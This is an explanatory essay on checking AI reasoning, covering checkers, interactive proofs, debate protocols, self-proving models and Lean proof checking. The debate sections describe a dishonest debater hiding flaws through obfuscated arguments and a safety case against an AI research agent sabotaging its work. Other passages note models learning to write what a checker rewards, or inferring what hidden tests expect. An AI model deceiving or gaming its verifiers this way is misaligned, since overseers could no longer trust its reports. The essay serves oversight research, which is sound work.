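# Verifying AI-generated reasoning without prescribing how a model should reason

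## What does it mean to check reasoning without prescribing it?

Verifying AI-generated reasoning means checking whether what an AI system has worked out is correct, such as a proof, a computer program, an answer in chemistry or a plan of action. The need for this has grown as the systems have become more capable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems specialised for mathematics solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025 at the level of a human gold medallist. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes the bottleneck as moving from producing candidate solutions to verifying them reliably.

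Developers can check whether an AI model's result is right, or they can require the model to reach it by an approved method. They often use the results of such checks to train the model, so a check that favours one style of reasoning can produce a model that reasons in that style, whether or not the style is any good. It is therefore worth separating checks on the work from demands about how to think, though distinguishing them takes some care.

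### Language models and their written reasoning

A language model is a neural network, a program in which many layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights so that the network does its task better. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text, where it learns to continue a passage one small piece at a time, and then refine it for particular purposes.

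Much of that refinement uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model produces an output, some procedure scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. For mathematics and programming the score often comes from a program. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the usual arrangement. The developer holds a question with a known answer *y*, the model writes some reasoning and a final answer, and the program assigns a reward *R*:

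*R* = 1 if the final answer matches *y*, and *R* = 0 otherwise.

Training raises the average of *R* over the questions. The formula contains no term for the reasoning.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out its work at length before answering. This text is called its chain of thought. Bengio and colleagues compare systems with and without reasoning using a riddle about something dark that lives high up until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and then explained fluently, line by line, how well it fit the clues. A reasoning model first went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on coffee beans. The fluent explanation for "sugar cube" shows that the presence of an explanation proves little.

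### What a checker does

A checker is any procedure, program, model or person that accepts or rejects a piece of work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts checkers into symbolic ones, such as a compiler or a program that compares answers; learned ones, models trained to score work; and hybrids, which might run a program's tests and then use a learned model to judge its style. All of them need a specification, an exact statement of the conditions a correct answer must satisfy.

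A checker is sound if it never accepts wrong work (a false acceptance), or does so only with a stated small probability. It is complete if it accepts correct work whenever the solver presents it properly, and rejecting such work is a false rejection.

Take the claim that 8,633 = 89 × 97. The specification calls for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,633. The checker multiplies 89 by 97, gets 8,633 and accepts. One solver may have found the factors by trial division, dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes; since 89 is the twenty-fourth prime, that takes 24 divisions. Another may have used Fermat's method, which looks for a way to write the number as a difference of two squares. The first whole number whose square exceeds 8,633 is 93, and

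93² − 8,633 = 8,649 − 8,633 = 16 = 4²,

so 8,633 = 93² − 4² = (93 − 4)(93 + 4) = 89 × 97, at the first attempt. A third solver may have guessed. The multiplication comes out the same for all of them.

This checker is both sound and complete, but small changes would introduce errors. If it compared only the last digits, it would accept 79 × 97, which is 7,663. If it looked for the exact text "89 × 97", it would reject "97 × 89". And if the specification left out the words "both greater than 1", the answer 1 × 8,633 would pass because of an error in the specification, not the checker. Factoring is also an unusually easy case, because the factors serve as their own certificate (information that makes an answer easy to confirm). Other claims may need a long certificate or an exchange of questions with the solver.

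Multiplying 89 by 97 checks the factors regardless of how they were found, and the philosophy of science has an older version of this separation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton treated a proper method as both the way to a result and part of the evidence for it. During the nineteenth century, it became widely accepted that an idea's merit does not depend on how anyone arrived at it. William Whewell wrote in 1840 that discovery begins with a "happy thought" for which nobody can prescribe a method, though he thought that developing and testing the idea could follow rules. Twentieth-century philosophers drew a sharper line between a "context of discovery" and a "context of justification", and a checker that multiplies the factors works entirely in the second.

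A false acceptance can do more harm than a false rejection. Balcan and colleagues point out that a system may build on a wrong step it has accepted, whereas after rejecting a correct step it can often just ask the model to try again. They also show that the two errors trade off. A checker that must never accept a wrong step has to reject any step whose correctness is even slightly uncertain, and in some of their examples, permitting one more false acceptance removes an arbitrarily large number of false rejections. Trying again works less well when the false rejections all fall on one unfamiliar method than when they fall at random. If a checker recognises only trial division, a solver who keeps offering Fermat's method will get nowhere until the solver changes method, so the checker influences the choice of method as well as the quality of the answer.

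### Three places to check

A checker can examine the output, the written steps or the internal computation.

The multiplication checks only the output. Suppose a solver writes "93² = 8,650, and 8,650 − 8,633 = 16". Both equations are false, but the errors cancel and the factors are still right, so a check of the output would miss the mistakes. A check of the steps would stop at the first equation. Balcan and colleagues formalise a step checker as a function that takes the problem and the steps so far and returns YES if the latest step is valid, assuming that the earlier ones are correct. The checker accepts the whole chain if it returns YES at every step; otherwise it reports the position of the first NO. They note that this certifies each step but doesn't measure progress. For example, the checker would accept a chain that correctly computes 93², 94² and 95² and then stops without finding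 any factors.

The internal computation is the hardest of the three to reach. An observer would have to read the activations and work out what they represent. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that developers of many leading systems do not share weights or activations with outside researchers. They recommend evaluating the written steps, which should be both valid (correct in themselves and consistent with the conclusion) and faithful (reflecting what the model relied on). The fact that a model wrote the steps does not guarantee that they are faithful.

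The case against checking only answers is that a model can get an answer right from memory or by a shortcut. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks drawn from real software projects, in which a model must repair some code and hidden tests grade the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, although the task description did not explicitly ask for it. The tests alone could not have revealed how GPT-5.2 reasoned about the task, but in its chain of thought the model recalled that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and inferred that the hidden tests would look for the new behaviour.

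Whether it matters that a solver guessed depends on what the person checking wants to know. Multiplying 89 by 97 is enough to confirm that they are factors of 8,633, even if the solver guessed them. But evidence of guessing would weaken the claim that the solver can factor the next number. Nwadike and colleagues are concerned with claims about ability, and their objection to answer-only checking is strong there. It has much less force against using an output check to confirm one particular result.

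### Four uses of a verdict

The simplest use of a verdict is to accept or reject finished work. For example, an engineer runs the tests, then merges the code or sends it back. This doesn't change the model's weights.

Developers can also use verdicts to pick the best of several attempts. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), researchers generated many solutions to each problem in a mathematics test set and kept the one that a learned checker ranked highest. They compared a checker trained on final results (outcome supervision) with one trained on verdicts about individual steps (process supervision). The step-trained checker picked solutions with correct answers more often, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. Selecting solutions this way also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but users will never see a way of working that the checker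 always ranks low.

Using the verdict as a reward in training changes the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by rewarding correct final results and a simple layout. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, report that its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model's written reasoning also grew longer, and it began to re-examine its steps and try alternatives.

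The remaining use is to require a format, as the layout reward does. R1-Zero had to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, so that a program could find the answer without having to understand the text around it. Other format requirements affect more than layout. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, and DeepSeek added a reward for consistent language for the later model DeepSeek-R1, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) includes an instruction for generating model solutions that also governs the content of the reasoning, which must allow a verifier to follow it and deduce the same answer.

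### When a check prescribes

A check prescribes reasoning if it rejects correct work because of how the model produced it, or if training on the check's results changes how the model reasons.

The part of this definition about training is broad enough that even a reward for correct answers prescribes reasoning to some degree. Guo and colleagues deliberately put no constraint on the content of R1-Zero's reasoning, on the hypothesis that patterns defined by humans might limit what the model could find, but training still changed the reasoning a great deal. R1-Zero moved towards whatever produced correct answers, whereas under process supervision people decide which steps deserve credit. OpenAI presented this in 2023 as an advantage, because it trains the model to write a chain of thought "endorsed by humans". Someone who needs to read the reasoning may welcome this deliberate prescription,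 provided that rewarding the text does not merely teach the model to write what the checker likes.

The part about rejection needs a restriction, because otherwise anyone could get around it by writing the approved method into the specification. For this purpose, the specification may describe the result and any actions that have effects of their own, but not the thinking. Suppose a teacher asks for the factors of 8,633, requires trial division, and marks Fermat's method wrong. Fermat's method, which uses a difference of squares, gives equally good factors, so the teacher is prescribing how to reason. This is true even if the teacher has a good reason, such as that the lesson is about trial division.

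Software tests can reject correct code because of how it was written. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved. One task asked for a tool to read a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The hidden tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed before the tests had checked their behavior. If other programs had needed to call the function by that name, the name would have been part of the required result, and the task could have stated it. The auditors found tests that enforced such details in 35.5% of the 138 tasks. This share is weak evidence about the other 362 tasks in the benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had not consistently solved.

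Some tests reject correct solutions without prescribing how to reach them. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for functions that were not requested in the task description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical routine, but the tests covered three, so a model that repaired only the described fault failed regardless of its method.

Finally, consider a rule that an AI agent, a model that can act on a computer, may not touch certain files. The checker compares a log of the agent's file operations with a list. The rule restricts conduct, and the checker would reach the same result whatever the agent had been thinking. It can reject a run that ends in a good repair, which resembles what the teacher did, but opening a file can expose private data and changing one can destroy someone's work, however good the final repair is. Fermat's method has no such effects.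 The framework of Balcan and colleagues allows both kinds of check, since its verifier can test whether a step follows from the previous work or whether an action is safe given the current plan.

The rule's effect on the agent's reasoning depends on how the owner enforces it. If the operating system refuses access, the agent's reasoning does not change. If developers train the agent with a penalty for each violation, its planning will probably change too, and the part of the definition about training applies. If the checker reads the chain of thought and penalises the agent for considering a forbidden file that it never opens, the rule now restricts reasoning.

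## When is checking an answer easier than finding it?

Checking the factors of 8,633 takes far less work than finding them by trial division, and the gap grows as the number gets larger. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product in a practical amount of time. Researchers in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, have found a similar gap in many other problems. Checking an answer to one of these problems, like multiplying the factors, doesn't depend on how the solver found it.

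### Short certificates

Suppose a conference organiser asks whether 40 talks can fit into five rooms over two days without double-booking any speaker. Finding a timetable may take a long search, but once someone proposes one, the organiser can compare the overlapping talks and check within minutes whether it works.

Yes-or-no problems of this kind belong to a class called NP. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, define a version of it with an explicit time limit *T*. Leaving aside an extra feature of their definition, a problem *L* belongs to the class if there is a checking program *M* that runs for at most *T* steps and satisfies

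*x* ∈ *L* if and only if there is a proof *y*, of length at most *T*, such that *M*(*x*, *y*) = 1.

Here *x* is the particular question, and *x* ∈ *L* means that its answer is "yes". For NP, *T* must be polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of *x*. The formula includes both soundness (when the answer is "no", no proof makes *M* accept) and completeness (when the answer is "yes", at least one proof does). It only requires that a proof exists, so it doesn't matter how anyone finds it.

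Certifying a "no" can be much harder. Nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that would always prove that no timetable works. Nobody has proved that finding certificates is harder than checking them, either, which is the P versus NP problem. Most theorists expect that finding them is harder, and the evidence is that decades of attempts to find fast algorithms have failed.

A checker that ignores how the solver found a certificate can still restrict which certificates it accepts. The Miller–Rabin test quickly detects that a large number is composite (has factors other than 1 and itself) without finding those factors. A checker that accepts only factors will reject a correct answer from a solver who used this test. A different checker could rerun the test and accept the answer.

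### Checking one answer at a time

Testing a program on sample inputs doesn't show that it works on others, and proving it correct on all inputs is laborious. In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed checking each answer as the program produces it. Their checker receives an input *x* and a program *P* that is supposed to compute some function. It may also run *P* on other inputs of its choice. If *P* is correct on all inputs, the checker must accept *P*(*x*) with high probability, and if *P*(*x*) is wrong, it must reject with high probability. If *P* is right about *x* but wrong elsewhere, the checker may either accept or reject. The checker doesn't use the program's code, so it still works if someone completely rewrites the program. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to run faster than *P*, not counting its calls to *P*, so that it couldn't just repeat the calculation.

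A certifying algorithm makes the checker's job easier by producing a certificate with every answer. The extended version of Euclid's algorithm does this for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 8,633 and 979, it returns 89 together with the multipliers 5 and −44:

5 × 8,633 − 44 × 979 = 43,165 − 43,076 = 89.

The checker confirms that 89 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 8,633 and 979 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 89, so no common divisor can be larger than 89. A faulty program might return 1, which also divides both numbers, but it could not supply multipliers that make the equation hold, because every sum of multiples of 8,633 and 979 is a multiple of 89.

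Some answers have no obvious certificate but yield to a random test. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised one in the 1970s for matrix multiplication. Take

*A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and the claimed product *C* = [[19, 22], [43, 51]],

where each inner bracket is a row. The last entry of *C* should be 50. The checker does not multiply *A* by *B*. It picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones, computes *Br*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares this with *Cr*. If *C* were the true product, the two would always agree.

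| *r* | *Br* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

Two of the four vectors expose the error, so *k* independent rounds miss it with probability 2⁻ᵏ. For matrices of any size, a wrong product passes a round with probability at most one half. To see why, suppose the entry of *C* in some row and column is wrong. Keep every entry of *r* fixed except the one that multiplies that column. Changing this entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between *Cr* and *A*(*Br*) in that row, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two values.

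For *n*-by-*n* matrices, each round multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 3*n*² multiplications of numbers. Multiplying the two matrices by the schoolbook method takes *n*³. With *n* = 1,000, twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong product passes all of them with probability below one in a million. This bound holds for every wrong *C*, including one designed to deceive, as long as the checker draws *r* after receiving *C*. A dishonest solver who knew in advance that *r* would be (1, 0) could submit the matrix above and pass.

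### Checking by asking questions

An interactive proof extends the idea to a conversation. The checker, called the verifier, questions a prover that may have far more computing power and may be lying.

A standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points turns one into the other, and the prover claims that two given graphs are not isomorphic. In each round, the verifier secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it was. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a sufficiently powerful prover can always answer. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph could equally have come from either, so the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is below one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give the verifier strong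 evidence that the graphs are not isomorphic, without revealing how the prover tells them apart.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, give a definition for questions with a single correct answer *F*\*(*x*). The verifier must run in polynomial time and meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** there is an honest prover that gets the verifier to accept *F*\*(*x*) with probability 1, for every *x*.
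- **Soundness:** for every prover, every *x* and every wrong answer *y*, the verifier accepts *y* with probability at most *s*.

Soundness must hold even against provers with unlimited computing power that know exactly how the verifier works. Completeness is a much weaker condition, because it requires only that one prover succeed. Amit and colleagues point out that classical proof systems guarantee nothing for a prover that is only "almost honest". A model with the right answer may fail verification if its argument is clumsy or in a form the protocol does not recognise.

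Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a prover, a result known as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. Writing out the winning strategy could require a reply to every possible sequence of opposing moves, far more than anyone could read. The verifier can check that a winning strategy exists without reading it in full.

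The theorem establishes that a protocol exists, but the honest prover may need exponential time to answer the verifier's questions, and no real AI system has that much time. The theorem also applies only to questions that someone has already stated precisely.

Much later work therefore requires proofs to be doubly efficient, with limits on the honest prover as well as the verifier. In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues (2024) show why this matters when a verifier checks whether someone has learned a good rule from data. If the honest prover had no limits, the verifier could use just a constant number of labelled examples for any class of yes-or-no functions. They regard a model that allows this as trivial.

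Checking a model's average score can require far less scoring than computing it. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) considers an auditor who wants to check a developer's claim about such an average, for example the model's accuracy or its share of harmless answers. In a simple version, the auditor sends a batch of inputs, the developer returns the scores, and the auditor checks that their average matches the claim and rescores a random few. To shift the average by *g*, the developer would have to falsify at least a fraction *g* of the scores, so rescoring on the order of 1/*g* of them is likely to catch a false one. The developer has to score about 1/*g*² outputs. If *g* is 0.01, the developer scores roughly 10,000 outputs and the auditor rescores 100, ignoring constant factors. The auditor may still have to collect all 10,000 inputs,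 so the method helps most when scoring takes the most work, for example when it requires human experts.

### Models trained to prove their answers

These theorems assume an honest prover, a role that a language model would have to learn. Amit and colleagues call a model self-proving if it produces an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is right. The model's verifiability β is the probability that the verifier accepts, averaged over the questions the model is likely to receive. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*, its soundness error, then the model must be correct at least β − *s* of the time.

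An ordinary benchmark also provides an average over questions, but someone who knows only that a model scores 90% on algebra cannot tell whether a particular answer is wrong. The advantage of a self-proving model is that the user can check that answer with a sound verifier. If the check fails, they can ask again or look for a better model.

Amit and colleagues propose two ways of training such a model. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of an honest prover's interactions that the verifier accepted. They classify this as process supervision because the model copies each message, and it steers the model towards the honest prover's way of arguing. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, which they classify as outcome supervision, the model interacts with the verifier and receives a reward for any argument that the verifier accepts.

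Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers. According to Papernotes' summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, the model reached 96% verifiability using transcript learning with annotated transcripts. But the task is an easy case for the theory, because Euclid's algorithm has supplied both answers and certificates for centuries. The experiment shows that a network can learn to produce a known kind of proof, but not that it can find proofs where people lack a method.

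For many tasks, nobody can write a sound verifier by hand. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) train the verifier as well as the prover. They design a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover responds as well as it can, and they prove that the game's equilibria correspond to valid interactive proofs. The result depends on minimising the verifier's worst error over all inputs. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which can be low even if the verifier always fails on some inputs.

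Hammond and Adam-Day's harder experiment used Python programs. They took solutions to programming problems and used GPT-4o-mini to insert a subtle bug into half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. After eight rounds of training, the best protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained to work alone. Some of that advantage probably arose because the solo verifier had drifted towards rejecting too much. When they corrected this in a further experiment, its accuracy rose a great deal, while the interactive protocols' average accuracy changed only slightly. The correction did improve every protocol's worst-case performance. They warn that their methods lack the strength of the complexity-theoretic results and should not be taken to guarantee safety.

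*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a goal between these two approaches. Its "trustable" verifier is learned from examples, but for most problems it must reject all false reasoning, even reasoning unlike the examples. It may also reject some correct reasoning, and its completeness is weighted by how often each kind of correct reasoning occurs. This could conceal a bias against unusual methods. If 98% of correct solutions to a problem use one method and 2% use another, a verifier that rejects only the rarer method is still 98% complete.

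### Debate

Another approach is to have a second AI system look for flaws in the answer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to argue about a question before a human judge in a zero-sum game. If both debaters play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE, whereas a judge who examines an answer directly can settle only questions in NP. In a first experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. When the debaters chose which six pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

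Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of how debate can reduce a large question to a small one. One model submits a large change to a program, and another claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a library, and the debate continues until the only remaining disagreement is about which version of the library is installed. The human judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

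Competition can greatly reduce the checker's work in other settings too. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) consider a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact. Testing a prediction requires an expensive experiment. Two provers, one of them honest, report what the experiments would show. If they disagree about a protein, the researcher tests that one case and then relies on the prover who was right, so a single experiment is enough to choose a model. The provers may have to work much harder, and Canetti and colleagues show that the strictest version of the guarantee generally requires them to expend exponential effort.

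The provers' effort is also a problem for debate. Irving and colleagues' result assumes an honest debater who can carry out exponentially long computations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge, which in the software example would mean documenting every part of the code in advance.

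A dishonest debater can exploit obfuscated arguments if the debaters do not write everything out. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each contains no factor. Both debaters can learn from the Miller–Rabin test that one of these claims is false. To win, the honest debater has to say which one, which would require factoring the number. The dishonest debater can make this argument without knowing the factors. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments also arose in experiments with human debaters.

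Brown-Cohen and colleagues' later protocol, prover-estimator debate, removes the need to locate the flaw. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge. The prover earns points for correctly identifying errors in the estimates.

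Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random, claims that 90% is too low, and the truth is then revealed, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so its average gain is zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find probabilities that the prover cannot gain by challenging, using an amount of computation that depends on the prover's own. A prover therefore gains almost nothing from hiding a flaw that it cannot find either.

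The drawback of this protection is that the protocol guarantees an honest prover success only if its argument is stable. An estimator can undermine a correct but unstable argument by assigning slightly low probabilities to many subclaims, so the prover must find a more stable one or lose. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. A sixth of all the studies would have to change sides to alter the majority, and ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all of 100 subclaims to be true, ρ is 100. The protocol therefore favours arguments with several independent supports over those in which every step is essential, as in many mathematical proofs.

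This restriction affects only completeness, because the estimator can defeat false arguments whether or not they are stable. The estimator's guarantee has a practical weakness, though, because the upper bound on its computation contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each stage. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. A trained model might need much less computation, but the theorem does not guarantee this. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that invalidated its main theorem, and three researchers who are now coauthors found and fixed the error.

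Experiments give debate modest support. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which judges did better with two debating models than with a single model arguing its case, but only slightly better than judges working alone. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the gain over judging alone was small partly because they had not trained the models to debate. Even if debate reliably rewarded true answers, much would remain to be shown. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, lists what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its work: that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate implies being mostly honest, that the agent stays honest in use, and that the setting it works in can tolerate some errors. The theorems on debate mainly concern the second claim.

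### Checks that a person can carry out

An algorithm carries out its checks exactly, but a person can misread a line or lose concentration. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask when someone could still rely on such checks to accept a model's claim without seeing inside the model or knowing how it reached its conclusion. They call this verifiability without transparency. Their conditions take the form of three numbers for each round of questioning:

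- *q*, the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person performs it correctly
- *c*, the lowest chance that the person does perform it correctly
- *a*, the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate response

A false claim passes a round with a probability of at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), assuming pessimistically that it passes whenever the person makes a mistake. The person rejects the claim after any failed round, and accepts it once the product of these bounds over the rounds falls below a chosen limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of accepting a false claim is then no higher than that limit, whatever strategy the model uses. The person accepts a true claim with a probability of at least the product of *a* × *c* over the rounds. Extra rounds make false acceptance less likely, but they also give a true claim more opportunities to fail.

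Zhang and colleagues compare five rounds of Freivalds' test, for which *q* = 1/2, with multiplying the matrices directly. Direct multiplication is a perfect check if the person makes no mistakes, but it is more demanding. Under their assumptions about human reliability, a person multiplying directly accepts a false product up to 6.2% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the five rounds, so only the five rounds meet the 5% target. But they did not measure human reliability, and direct multiplication also meets the target when they assume it is half as demanding.

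Breaking a claim into small checks does not always make it easy to verify. Suppose a conference timetable must meet 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random in each round. If the timetable fails only one requirement, each round has a 1% chance of selecting it. If the organiser has a 90% chance of carrying out each check correctly, they would need more than 300 rounds without finding a failure to bring the risk of accepting a faulty timetable below 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker. Freivalds' test works so well because each round has at least a 50% chance of detecting an error anywhere in the matrix.

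Without such a guarantee, questioning a model can mislead. Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model questioned another and decided whether to accept its answer. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers without any revision, and 15% of its wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku did worse than chance, accepting 25% of Sonnet's correct answers and 32% of its wrong ones. In a stronger pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 73% of GPT-5.5's correct answers to those harder questions and 37% of its wrong ones. These results do not test the theorems, because the questioning models chose their own challenges and had no known value of *q*. They suggest, however, that a plausible exchange is weak evidence when the questioner cannot check the replies.

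### Informal claims and undecidable questions

All these guarantees concern precisely stated claims. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements and creative work, where there may be no definite truth to check, and they note that verifying a formal statement does not show that it captures what the user meant. The theory of debate deals with informal questions by treating human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that the protocol takes as correct by definition. It shows how to reach a conclusion with few human judgements, but if those judgements are mistaken, the protocol will reproduce the mistake.

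Some exact questions are also beyond any general procedure. A theorem published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 concerns properties of what programs compute, such as returning 0 for every input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, suppose an algorithm could decide whether a program always returns 0. Take any program *Q* with an input *w*, and write a new program that ignores its own input, runs *Q* on *w*, and then returns 0. The new program always returns 0 if *Q* stops on *w*, and never returns anything if it does not. The algorithm could therefore tell whether *Q* stops on *w*, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program and input.

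Rice's theorem does not apply to a single neural network with a fixed limit on the length of its input, because there are only finitely many inputs to try. Trying them all is impractical, though, since a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs that are 1,000 pieces long. The theorem still applies to programs that a model writes for other people to run.

Despite the theorem, a checker can still verify a particular program that comes with a proof. Consider a program that takes a whole number, subtracts 1 until it reaches zero, and then returns 0. Its author can supply a short proof: the number gets smaller at every step and cannot fall below zero, so the loop must end. The checker only has to confirm that each line of the proof follows from the rules of logic and the program's text, which is how proof checkers such as Lean work. It doesn't have to find the proof or judge programs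 that come without one.

Rice's theorem limits how complete such a checker can be. If every program had an acceptable proof that it always returns 0 or an acceptable proof that it does not, an algorithm could find that proof by trying all possible proofs in order of length. This would be a general procedure of the kind Rice ruled out, so a sound checker must leave some programs unresolved. For other programs, nobody yet knows whether a proof exists. One such program starts from any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and returns 0 once it reaches 1. Whether it always reaches 1 is the Collatz problem, which has been open since the 1930s. If an AI system found a proof by an unfamiliar method, the checker that accepted the countdown program could check that proof too.

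## What does a formal proof checker establish about a proof nobody has read?

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013, and according to Lean FRO's *About* page, the non-profit Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) has worked on it since 2023. Lean's users have built Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems. In November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. He released Lean code and no paper, so other mathematicians had to judge the proof by running checkers on it.

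### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement, which is the specification, and a proof term, which is an expression that proves the statement. Lean treats statements as types, like "whole number" or "list" in other programming languages, and a proof of a statement is an object of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the right type.

Here is a very small theorem, which states that if P and Q are both true, then so are Q and P:

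`theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

The statement comes before the `:=` and the term after it. The term is a function. It takes a proof `h` of "P and Q", which is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q, and returns the two in the opposite order. Since `h.2` proves Q and `h.1` proves P, the new pair proves "Q and P", as the statement requires. Lean would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` because its type would not match the statement.

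Nobody writes long proofs like this by hand. Authors use tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this expression", and a large part of Lean called the elaborator turns them into terms. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the terms. If a tactic has a bug and produces a bad term, the kernel should catch it, so, as de Moura writes in his slides *Lean*, "You don't need to trust me, or my automation." Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts balance without knowing the business.

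The kernel receives only the finished terms and their statements. They don't record whether a person or a language model found the proof, how many attempts failed, or whether anyone understood it. If a tactic produced a different term for `swap`, the kernel would accept that too.

Proofs also need axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib relies on three:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
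- `Quot.sound`: mathematicians can treat equivalent objects as one, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection known not to be empty. The rule that every statement is either true or false follows from this, with the help of the other two.

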